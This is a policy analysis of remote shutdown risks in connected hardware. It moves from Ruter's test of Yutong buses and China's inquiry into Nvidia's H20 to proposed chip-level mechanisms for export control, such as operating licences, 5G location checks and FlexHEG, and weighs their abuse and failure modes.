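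In 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, away from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Only the Yutong could receive software updates over the air. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that the manufacturer also had access to the control system for the bus's battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

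Ruter did not report an actual shutdown, a qualification that later accounts sometimes omit. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, writes that the access allowed Yutong to disable the buses "remotely at will", which goes further than Ruter's conclusion.

Yutong denies that it could do this. It called remote control "technically impossible" because the unit that handles the bus's data connection has no physical link to the steering, propulsion or brakes (Sustainable Bus, *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). Its British dealer, Pelican, told routeone that Yutong cannot change the software or slow a bus down without the owner's involvement. A Yutong spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2025) said the company encrypts its data and uses it only for maintenance and improvement.

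Ruter worried mainly that an update to the battery or power system could leave a bus unable to move, but much of Yutong's reply is about whether someone in China could steer one. The company's denial of any link to the propulsion system comes closer to addressing Ruter's worry, though it also acknowledges that the buses receive software over the air. A public test in which engineers tried to disable a bus through an update would be better evidence than either side's statements.

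Ruter also found that the bus would be easy to protect because its systems are not closely integrated and only one connection links the critical ones to the outside. Ruter can cut that connection, or delay incoming signals long enough to examine an update before it reaches the bus. It is now installing such controls but warns that the next generation of buses will be harder to isolate. The tests led experts to vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong uses. The platform's provider has since fixed them, but an intruder might have used them to reach the buses even if Yutong had behaved well.

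Other places avoid the problem by refusing remote updates. Steel told Canberra legislators in *Answer to question on notice* (2025) that the city's Yutong buses have never had over-the-air updates enabled. The operator installs new software itself. The roughly 600 Yutong buses in England are also updated in workshops, according to a letter from the transport secretary summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026).

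Assurances based on paperwork are weaker. In September 2026, Movia, the public transport agency for the Copenhagen area, published an assessment by the consultancy EY and said the assessment gave no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. But EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026). Such an assessment is unlikely to find a hidden command, though it can find a missing policy.

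The weakness could affect any modern bus, not only Yutong's, whatever its country of origin, according to *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), an August consultation paper from Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet. The ministry was more concerned about dependence on a few suppliers. Without new measures, it expects that by 2033 about 60% of Norway's buses will come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. A cyberattack on a single supplier could then disable a large part of the fleet.

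The ministry considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would attack their own country's brands. Yutong has a strong commercial reason not to disable its buses. Its overseas bus sales brought in 21.11 billion yuan in 2025, about 58% of its revenue from buses, and a deliberate shutdown in Oslo would frighten buyers everywhere. That incentive protects customers reasonably well in peacetime, but less so in a war or a serious trade dispute, when a government could order the company to act against its own interests. The ministry expects the risk to grow if relations worsen.

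Nvidia's foreign customers are in a similar position. They depend on a company that has strong commercial reasons to keep their chips running, but whose government might want some of them stopped. They also rely more heavily on one supplier, because most of the chips come from Nvidia. However, Nvidia's updates for H100 servers already work much as Yutong's do in Canberra, in that the operator downloads and installs the firmware. Nvidia therefore has less direct access to an H100 than Yutong apparently had to the bus in the mountain. A rule requiring automatic updates would remove much of this difference.

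### Protecting an AI fleet

Most safeguards deal with only some of these dangers. The table applies them to AI chips.

| Safeguard | Mistake by the vendor | Intruder | Deliberate act by the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | No help, because the vendor signs the faulty version too | Blocks forged firmware, but not misuse of legitimate commands | No help |
| Staged rollout | Limits the damage from common faults | Helps if the intruder cannot skip the stages | Helps if operators control the pace and the shutdown starts at once |
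| Installation by the operator | Lets cautious operators wait | Closes the vendor's network as a direct route to the chips | Allows a delay, but may not reveal a hidden function |
| Isolated management network | No help | Makes the power controls harder to reach | Blocks a remote command, but not a timer in the firmware |

Having the operator install the software helps in every column, but only if the operator is competent. AI data centres have professional staff, spare servers and a strong financial reason to test updates, so they are better placed than the households with Viasat modems or the many offices that had nobody on hand to repair a crashed computer. The advantage is smaller for a new neocloud that has bought thousands of GPUs but hired few engineers.

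Inspecting an update is harder for AI operators than for Ruter. Operators can easily hold one back, but they cannot read Nvidia's closed firmware, and a test will not reveal a function that stays inactive until a certain date or command. Isolating the servers does not stop a function triggered by a date, because a timer in the firmware needs no message from outside.

An operator can, however, block a remote command and still serve its customers, because a firewall can let their traffic through and drop the chipmaker's. A remote off switch would therefore work poorly against smugglers, who have the strongest reason to block it. It could most easily reach the chips of honest operators who had kept the connection open to pass their location checks.

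## China's inquiry into the Nvidia H20 and the claim of a kill switch

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* describes the regulator's concern as the possibility that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The H20 is a less powerful relative of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its export rules in late 2023. The United States banned H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July, according to The Sun's *Nvidia H20 chips face security concerns in China says state media*. The summons came about two weeks after the reversal.

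### The regulator's evidence

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's two reasons for summoning Nvidia. The CAC said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. Its statement contained no code, test results or description of a particular flaw.

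Neither reason shows that anyone could track or stop an H20. Lawmakers' demand for a function suggests that the chips don't already have it, and a company can have a mature technology without building it into a product. The tracking claim is more plausible than the shutdown claim. H100s can already sign the random numbers that a timed location check needs, but Petrie's 2024 proposal for H100s treated shutdown as something still to be developed.

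Still, China had some reason to be suspicious. A week before the summons, the US government's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had also warned that foreign manufacturers might hide backdoors in chips and use them to switch on cameras or microphones. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

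The CAC asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit "relevant proof materials", in the wording of China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). It did not say publicly what would count as proof.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the fines Nvidia risked were trivial, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review could have cost it much more. The CAC began such a review of the US memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and ruled within two months that the company had failed it. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

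Nvidia replied on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, still demanded "convincing security proofs". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reminded consumers that they could choose not to buy the chips. It also said that hardware backdoors could allow a remote shutdown, but that possibility is not evidence that the H20 has a backdoor.

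### From the H20 to the H200

Within weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A government that feared a remote shutdown would protect such work first. But the notices also steered demand towards Chinese chipmakers, so it is unclear from them which motive mattered more.

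China's treatment of the more powerful H200 is better evidence. The US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the chip to approved Chinese customers, and later approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. China was slower to let the chips in. In May 2026, Nvidia still had no revenue from H200 sales there.

In July, Chinese officials told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that the total might be less than 200,000. It attributes the earlier delay to a wish to protect China's own chip industry and a fear that American chips posed a cybersecurity risk. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought that Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of computing power for training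 AI models but remained committed to self-sufficiency.

The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences. Most of each company's US-approved allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without explaining why, having sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the previous quarter (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

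The H20 and H200 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, so a kill switch hidden in the design of one would probably be in the other too. A government convinced that Washington could turn these chips off would be unlikely to let its leading AI companies have tens of thousands of them. Small quotas limit the damage from a shutdown, so Beijing may have accepted the risk. But a wish to protect domestic chipmakers explains the quotas at least as well, without assuming that Beijing has secret evidence about the H20.

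Chinese business media reacted calmly when Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Caixin's *英伟达要求新云公司追踪芯片位置 合规官将向黄仁勋汇报* (2026) neutrally describes the requirement and its role in BIS audits. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a technology-press report on ifeng, cautions readers not to mistake the software for a built-in GPS tracker or a remote shutdown system.

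State media were more hostile to US policy in general. A week before the announcement, Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times article *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) accused US officials of using the controversy around Huang, who had briefly resigned that month, as a pretext for tighter chip controls.

One likely reason for the calm is that Fleet Intelligence runs mainly on servers outside China. If the requirement turns out to cover cloud companies in mainland China, the CAC would have a much more concrete reason to summon Nvidia than it had in 2025.

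### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia gave a fuller reply in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, saying that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It was responding both to people who suspected that its GPUs already had kill switches and to American policymakers and commentators who wanted to require them.

The main argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security relies on several layers of protection, so that one mistake does not bring down the whole system, but a kill switch bypasses all of them. Anyone who learns how to trigger it, by stealing a secret, bribing an employee or finding a bug, can stop every chip that has it. Nvidia points out that its GPUs are also in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so a shutdown could endanger people who have nothing to do with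 export controls.

A kill switch is a greater risk in a larger fleet. An attacker who stole a secret that could disable 4 million H100s could shut down $120 billion of equipment, and the secret would be no harder to steal than one that controlled fewer chips. The designers could give every chip a different secret, but then somebody would have to keep a list of them all, and attackers would target the list instead.

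Nvidia adds that a flaw in the chip itself would be permanent. Chipmakers and governments rushed to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor vulnerabilities made public in 2018, and Nvidia argues that deliberately creating such a weakness makes no sense. Foreign customers would also have good reason to buy elsewhere.

Supporters of kill switches sometimes compare them to a phone's remote wipe. Nvidia rejects the comparison because remote wipe is optional software that the user controls. It instead compares a GPU kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

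The distinction is sound, and it exposes a difficulty for export control. Remote wipe protects an owner from a thief, so the owner has good reason to turn it on. When the owner is the suspected smuggler, a switch the owner controls is useless for enforcement, and Nvidia objects to giving anyone else control.

Nvidia's argument applies best to secret or permanent functions in hardware and only weakly to report-only software, which Nvidia itself endorses if customers know about it and agree to it. The original Fleet Intelligence met that standard, since Nvidia offered it as an optional service that customers could adapt. The new requirement meets it less clearly. Neoclouds still install the agent themselves, but their consent means less if they could lose their supply of chips by refusing.

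### The flaw in the Clipper chip

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The National Security Agency designed it so that authorities with legal permission could still listen in. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it, an arrangement called key escrow.

For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key to encrypt the conversation. The sending chip also transmitted a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number, the temporary key encrypted with the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors or tampering. Investigators could decrypt the field to learn the serial number, ask the two agencies for their halves of that chip's key, and combine the halves to recover the temporary key.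 The receiving chip decrypted a call only if the field had a valid checksum, which was supposed to stop people from leaving the field out.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the 16-bit checksum was too short. It had only 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 possible values, so someone could generate random fields until one passed the test, which takes 65,536 attempts on average. Blaze's prototype needed about 42 minutes, which was too slow for an ordinary phone call but fast enough for an email. The receiving chip accepted the false field and decrypted the message, but investigators who opened the field found a meaningless number instead of the key.

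Nvidia says the flaws could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. Blaze's attack instead let users keep the encryption while shutting out the government, and it did not let outsiders listen to anyone's calls. The main lesson for AI chips is therefore that smugglers might evade a kill switch, for example by blocking remote commands. This strengthens Nvidia's case against kill switches, but for a somewhat different reason than the one the company gives.

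The escrowed keys were a single point of failure, but few people bought Clipper phones and there is no public evidence that anyone stole the keys. A wiretapping case in Greece illustrates the danger better. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated the lawful interception functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The manufacturer had included these functions for police use, but Vodafone had not been using them.

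### What a chipmaker can already do

Nvidia's denial concerns functions in its chips today. Nvidia still has the powers that any chipmaker has through signed firmware, updates and device certificates. A device certificate is the chipmaker's signed statement that a key belongs to one of its genuine chips. The table shows how each power would affect a chip already in a data centre.

| Action by the chipmaker | Needs the owner's cooperation? | Effect on the chip | Effect on services that rely on attestation |
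|---|---|---|---|
| Sign harmful firmware | Yes, the owner normally has to install it | Can stop or slow it, perhaps permanently | They fail if the chip stops |
| Withhold updates | No | It keeps running its current software | They may fail later if verifiers reject old firmware |
| Revoke the device certificate | No | It keeps computing | They fail wherever the verifier checks for revocation |

Harmful firmware comes closest to a kill switch, and it could be written to act only on chips with particular serial numbers. Nvidia could deliver it through the firmware stored on the GPU or through its data-centre drivers, which load additional signed firmware each time they start. An owner who never installs a full firmware update may therefore still receive new code with a driver.

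The owner has to install the software, and a Chinese company would probably stop installing anything from Nvidia once a serious dispute began. A harmful function would therefore have to arrive beforehand, in an update that looked routine, and stay inactive until someone needed it. If anybody found it, the signed file would be lasting evidence against Nvidia, and customers everywhere would have reason to distrust its next update. That risk is a deterrent, but as with Yutong, a government order might override it.

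Nvidia can withhold updates without the owner's cooperation. A cluster that stops receiving them can still train the same models, but the harm grows as attackers discover flaws that the owner cannot fix and as new AI software stops supporting old drivers. Owners can reduce this harm by getting the update files from another customer, since the signature on a package meant for a server in Singapore is also valid in Shenzhen.

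Some of Nvidia's licensed software does depend on continuing permission. Its vGPU software, which divides a GPU among several virtual machines, reduces a virtual machine's performance if that machine cannot obtain a licence. An owner who uses the whole GPU directly does not need this software.

Revoking a certificate would change nothing inside the chip, so it is even less like turning the chip off. Nvidia would mark the certificate as invalid in its own records, and a verifier that checked those records would reject the chip's signed statements, even if the firmware was normal. The owner could not prevent this by blocking updates.

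Suppose a cloud company has 8,000 GPUs and rents 2,000 of them to hospitals and banks that require attestation before sending private data. If Nvidia revoked all 8,000 certificates, those customers' software would reject the 2,000 GPUs, but the other 6,000 could go on training models for customers who never check. The company would lose perhaps a quarter of its business. A smuggler that trained its own models would lose almost nothing, and could even keep using attestation internally by running a verifier that ignored the revocation.

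None of these powers lets Nvidia reliably stop a particular smuggled chip at short notice. But together they create considerable dependence on Nvidia for a law-abiding customer that installs updates promptly and sells attested services, even if the company's denial is true.

### Why absence is hard to prove

The CAC could prove that the H20 has a kill switch by demonstrating it once. To disprove the allegation, Nvidia would have to account for everything in the chip and its firmware, and then show that the chips it sold match that account.

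Testing does not rule out a kill switch, because a hidden function can wait for a secret command. If the command is a random 128-bit number, there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possibilities, and a laboratory that tried a billion every second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all. A chip could also run normally for millions of hours and still contain the function, if nobody had sent the command.

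An audit can do better than guessing commands, because the auditor reads the firmware's source code. The auditor might find an undocumented instruction, a suspicious timer or an ordinary bug that an attacker could exploit. But the auditor also needs to know that the chips run the code under review. One solution is a reproducible build, in which independent people compile the same source code and get exactly the same file. They can then compare the file's hash with the one the chip reports through attestation.

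British officials faced this problem with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. From 2010, engineers at a centre that Huawei funded in Banbury examined the company's equipment and source code. A board led by British intelligence later oversaw their work. In 2018, after the engineers had worked for eight years with Huawei's cooperation, the board could offer only limited assurance about the risks, partly because the engineers could not confirm that the code they had read matched the software in British networks.

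A similar centre for Nvidia in China would be politically awkward. The CAC would probably trust only auditors it had chosen, but giving them the firmware's source code could help Chinese intelligence find vulnerabilities to use against other Nvidia customers. An auditor acceptable to both governments might be hard to find.

Open firmware would let anyone inspect the code. In 2022 Nvidia published the source code for part of its Linux GPU driver, but not for the firmware that the driver loads into the chip. Publishing the firmware source too, with reproducible builds, could give outsiders good evidence that a particular version contains no obvious shutdown command, though a subtle one might still look like an honest mistake.

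Auditing the software or publishing its code would not verify the hardware. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the fixed code that measures the firmware is part of the chip. A malicious chip could therefore report the correct hash while running different firmware. Inspectors could take sample chips apart and compare them with the published design. If someone had tampered with 1% of the chips, inspecting 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. If a kill switch were part of the official design, every sample would match, and inspectors would have to recognise the switch there.

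Owner-controlled keys would limit what Nvidia could do later, because the chip would run new firmware only if both Nvidia and the owner had signed it. Owners can already decline an update, but requiring their signature would also block firmware from an intruder who had taken over the server's management controller and stolen Nvidia's signing key. It would not reveal a function already on the chip, and an owner who signed without inspecting the code would gain little protection against Nvidia.

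A stronger version would let owners run firmware they wrote themselves, without Nvidia's signature. This would give Chinese companies the most convincing protection against a harmful update, because they could replace all of the chip's changeable code. It would also let a smuggler remove a location check. Even the two-signature rule would let a smuggler block an update that added one.

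## Chips designed to stop without authorisation

A smuggler can block a command that tells a chip to stop. Several designs therefore let the chip run only while it holds valid permission. If the smuggler blocks messages to the chip, the next permission never arrives, and the chip stops when its current one expires. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues consider this approach the only reliable way to build a remote off switch (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025).

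In 2026 these designs were still proposals, simulations and early prototypes. They differ mainly in how a chip gets permission. A regulator grants permission under an operating licence, a design proposed in 2024. In 5G CATS, the chip must prove its location. FlexHEG could enforce almost any rule that a second processor beside the chip can check.

### Operating licences that run out

An operating licence is a small signed file that lets one chip do a limited amount of work. In Petrie's 2024 design, it contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. His example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

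When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks that the regulator's signature is valid, that the licence names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has already used. It then records the number and counts down the licence's allowance as the chip runs. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts until it finds another licence.

Licensing the chips does not require an internet connection. An operator can email a list of chips to the regulator and carry the licences into an isolated data centre on a drive, which is why Petrie calls the method "offline licensing". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also proposes periodic reauthorisation for sites without a permanent connection, and acknowledges that enforcement there would be slower.

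A licence contains no evidence of where the chip is, so the regulator has to rely on what the owner writes in the application, and a smuggler can lie. Petrie proposes that the regulator stop issuing licences for chips that inspectors find missing. That would not have helped much in the Super Micro case if the dummy servers had fooled the inspectors, because the regulator would have kept licensing the chips in the real servers.

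Counting cycles also lets an owner save up licences before an expected cut-off, because a switched-off chip uses none of its allowance. Petrie suggests that the regulator demand signed evidence that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. Honest owners can lose allowance they haven't used, because a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence.

The chip has to record each licence's number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, so that no one can reuse the licence. Petrie suggests one-time fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 spare fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences and more than eight years with monthly ones.

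New hardware could make the check harder to bypass. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes another of Petrie's designs, which spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks the licence and controls some essential circuitry. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they would be exposed, with no single protective barrier around them.

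### Location checks over 5G

In November 2026, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues at Texas A&M University published *5G CATS*, which describes a design that makes a chip's permission to run depend on its location. The GPU's package contains a 5G radio, a cryptographic engine and an interlock, which is a circuit that can stop the chip from computing. Each approved site has a private 5G cell, run by a licensed carrier or another independent company and never by the chips' owner. A verifier, such as a regulator, knows where the cell is and uses it as a landmark.

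The verifier sends the chip a random number through the cell at an unpredictable moment. The chip returns its identity, a message number and the identity of the cell it is using, and protects the reply with a secret session key. The verifier measures the round-trip time and checks the reported cell against the carrier's records. If all the checks pass, it sends a signed lease with an expiry time, and the interlock lets the chip compute until then.

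If a check fails, the verifier sends no lease. The chip stops when its current lease expires and starts again after the next successful check. Disconnecting the radio also stops the chip. Because the radio is in the package, the timed messages do not pass through the server's operating system or network card. The operator could interfere with the messages there, and irregular delays would make the measurement less precise.

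The radio signal covers only a short distance, so a chip in Shenzhen could not use a cell in Johor directly. Its holder would have to relay the messages by fibre, which adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip for each kilometre. The verifier's time limit *T* has to be long enough for nearly all honest replies. Any difference between *T* and the fastest honest reply, *T*<sub>min</sub>, leaves room for a relay of length

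*d* = *v* × (*T* − *T*<sub>min</sub>) / 2

where *v* is the speed of light in fibre. Ordinary 5G leaves a lot of room because a device has to wait for its turn to transmit. In the simulated ordinary cell, turns came every 10 ms, so a reply that a relay had delayed by a few milliseconds often caught the same turn as an honest one. 5G CATS uses a low-latency service with a turn every 1.25 ms.

The design builds on PowerCATS, an earlier 2026 system that timed signals sent over the power line. Power lines are poorly suited to precise timing because signals weaken as they travel and pick up noise whenever other equipment switches on or off. Rajaraman and colleagues compare their simulation results with PowerCATS's published figures.

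| | PowerCATS | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a round trip | 10.6–14.2 ms | 56.4 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Gap between the limit and the fastest honest reply | Not published | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Estimated relay that fits in the gap | Not published | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay length from which every check fails | Not published | 2,000 km | 300 km |
| How far the verifier can be from the chip and still detect an attacker 3,000 km away | 291–619 km | No safe distance | 1,410 km |

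A relay from Shenzhen to Johor, about 2,600 km, would fail every 5G CATS check. A relay from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk, about 100 km, would be harder to detect. In simulation, the verifier rejected 1% of checks with a 50 km relay and 27% with a 150 km relay, so a chip in Kaliningrad could keep computing most of the time. To catch such chips, the verifier flags any chip that fails nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. With a 100 km relay, this rule flagged all 20 simulated chips after a median of 374 checks, or about 16 days if checks were hourly.

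Honest chips also fail checks occasionally, because the researchers set the time limit so that about one honest reply in 1,000 is too slow. PowerCATS responds to a failure by overwriting a key that the chip needs to decrypt its startup code, so the chip can never start again. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied this rule to their simulated timings, it permanently disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. Under the lease rule, no honest chip stopped for longer than one round, and the failure count flagged none of them.

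5G CATS has been simulated but not built. The simulation covered one chip at a time, 300 m from the base station in an otherwise empty cell, whereas thousands of chips might share a cell in a data centre. The researchers specified the comparison with the carrier's records but didn't simulate it, and they tested the lease rule on timings from earlier simulations. The comparison with PowerCATS is uneven because the PowerCATS figures come from a formula that assumes no queues.

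The estimated relay distance depends heavily on how the carrier sets up the cell. Time slots of 1 ms instead of 0.25 ms would increase it from 260 to 973 km, and neither the chip nor the verifier could correct for this.

### FlexHEG's second processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would place a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything outside it. This processor can inspect the data and instructions going in and out, sign statements about them, and block work that breaks a rule. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips. If its sensors detect an intrusion, they erase the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

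FlexHEG can be configured for verification only, so that the processor signs claims, for example that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computing, without stopping anything. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) divides enforcement into rules that apply equally to every user and discretionary measures such as licences. Discretionary measures are easier to use for coercion, because a licence authority can simply refuse to renew one company's licence, whereas a general limit on training size is poorly suited to targeting a single company.

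Even general rules could give someone a way to shut down the chips. To keep the rules current, the guarantee processor might require a firmware update every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived. Whoever signs the updates could then stop every chip by refusing to sign.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, but it estimates that new chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a chipmaker starts work. If work started in December 2026, the replacement would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034. An existing prototype measures power use but is far from being able to control a chip.

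Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found enforcement built into chips among the least mature. It is also unclear how much a chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a guarantee processor. The H100's memory can transfer about 3 terabytes per second, so the guarantee processor would be easier to place on the much slower connection to the wider network.

### What existing chips can gain

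Software on the server can record what a chip did, but it cannot prevent the operator from running different software. Firmware can do more because the chip will not start without it, but the full designs need new components.

| Function | On existing chips | With new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record of workloads | Software in a protected part of the server | Guarantee processor that sees the data directly |
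| Operating licence | Probably, through firmware, on chips with rollback protection and secure memory | Many separate checks inside the chip |
| FlexHEG rules | Partly, by replacing the network card | Processor built into the AI chip |
| Protection against tampering | Seals, cameras or an added enclosure | Enclosure built in before sale |
| 5G CATS | No | Radio, cryptographic engine and interlock in the GPU package |
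| Reduced speed | Probably, by lowering the clock speed | Selective limits on the chip's memory system |

IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that security has to begin in the hardware. Some verification could in theory rely on cryptography alone, but the paper calls these methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. An attacker with physical access to a chip can disturb its voltage as it checks a firmware signature, and a chip without protection against this may accept a forgery.

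Retrofits are still attractive because the chips already installed will run for years. The funding call *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* prioritises firmware updates and retrofits over designs that need new chips. But an operating licence added by firmware would not affect smuggled chips whose holders never install it. If new chips needed permission to run, older chips that did not might also become more valuable to smugglers.

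### False alarms and a failed licence server

If a verifier checks 100,000 honest chips once a day, and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it will wrongly flag 100 chips a day on average. Automatic enforcement would stop each of those chips. A report-only mechanism would lead to an enquiry for each one instead. At half an hour per enquiry, that is 50 hours of work a day, enough for six or seven full-time staff.

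If the stopped chips restart after passing the next day's check, the direct loss is 2,400 GPU-hours a day, worth $4,800 at $2 per GPU-hour. A permanent lock like the one in PowerCATS would instead destroy 100 chips a day, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. Without replacements, the fleet would lose about 31% of its chips in a year.

Even temporary stops can be expensive in a large training job. Suppose 16,000 of the chips work on one job that halts whenever any of them stops, and it takes 15 minutes to swap in a spare and restart. If the checks are spread over the day, the job halts about 16 times and loses four hours, or $128,000 of computing. Checking all the job's chips at once would stop the same number of chips, but the job would restart only once.

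The simplest improvement is to repeat a failed check before the old permission expires. If errors were independent, one chip in a million would fail both checks, and the fleet would lose one chip every ten days instead of 100 a day. Real errors often share a cause, such as a congested connection, so the improvement would be smaller.

Licences fail differently because one broken server can affect every chip that depends on it. Suppose the 100,000 chips have licences that last 30 days, their renewal dates are spread evenly, and each chip renews on its last day. If the licence server fails for three days, about 10% of the licences expire and 10,000 chips stop. They are idle for a day and a half on average, so the company loses $720,000 of computing time.

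A grace period lets a chip continue for a while after its licence expires. For an outage of *D* days, a licence of *L* days and a grace period of *g* days, the share of chips that stop is

(*D* − *g*) / *L*

as long as *D* is longer than *g* and the result is no more than 1. With one day's grace, 6.7% of the chips stop. With three days or more, none do. Even renewal dates are an optimistic assumption, however. If the company installed all its licences on the same day, an outage that began on the renewal date would stop the whole fleet unless there was a grace period.

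Short permissions make chips more vulnerable to outages of the verification service. Rajaraman and colleagues do not specify the length of a 5G CATS lease, but if it were one hour, a failed verifier would stop every chip within an hour. A short lease helps catch a moved chip quickly, but it requires the verification service to be about as reliable as the data centre's power supply.

### Enforcement as a remedy and as a weapon

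The argument for enforcement is that reporting a smuggled chip's location does not stop anyone from using the chip. BIS might learn that 8,000 GPUs are in Shenzhen, but it cannot send officers to collect them. If the GPUs needed a new licence every month, they would be worth little to a buyer who could not get one. That would reduce the price smugglers could charge, and perhaps deter some of them from exporting the chips.

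*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments consider requiring that new chips work only if they can prove their location. Petrie and colleagues add that automatic rules can restrain actors that punishment does not deter, such as terrorist groups and powerful states. Enforcement could also help honest buyers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the United States could deactivate diverted chips, it would have less reason to restrict sales to whole countries that smugglers route chips through.

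Opponents worry that an intruder could stop the chips by attacking the licensing service, or that a government could stop them in a trade dispute by declining to renew their licences. A firewall can block an unwanted remote command, but here it would make the chips stop sooner by blocking licence renewals.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a "significant potential for abuse". They also point out that location checks can become a disguised licence system. If a chip must get an answer from a landmark to keep running, whoever controls the landmark can stop the chip by withholding the answer, even if the chip has never moved.

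Automatic enforcement, such as a location check in firmware, would hinder ordinary smugglers more than a state that can afford to break the chip's protection. Law-abiding foreign customers would depend on the licence authority in either case, so the safeguards on its power are especially important.

### Safeguards on the power to stop chips

One proposed safeguard is to divide the power to license chips among several keyholders, such as different governments. If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* keyholders, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop the chips. Raising *k* makes it harder for a small group to issue licences but easier for one to stop the chips, as the table shows for five keyholders.

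| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Keys a thief needs to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against forgery but allows any one government to shut down the fleet. Requiring only one prevents this, but a smuggler then needs just one friendly government. Requiring three is a reasonable compromise if the keyholders are independent, but three close allies acting together could stop the chips as easily as a sole owner of the key could.

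The same division of power should apply to firmware, or the chipmaker could bypass the keyholders by changing the rules in an update. FlexHEG includes this protection. For location checks, Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips accept landmarks run by different states and contact them anonymously, so that a landmark cannot single out one customer. They admit that a landmark's owner could refuse to answer anonymous requests.

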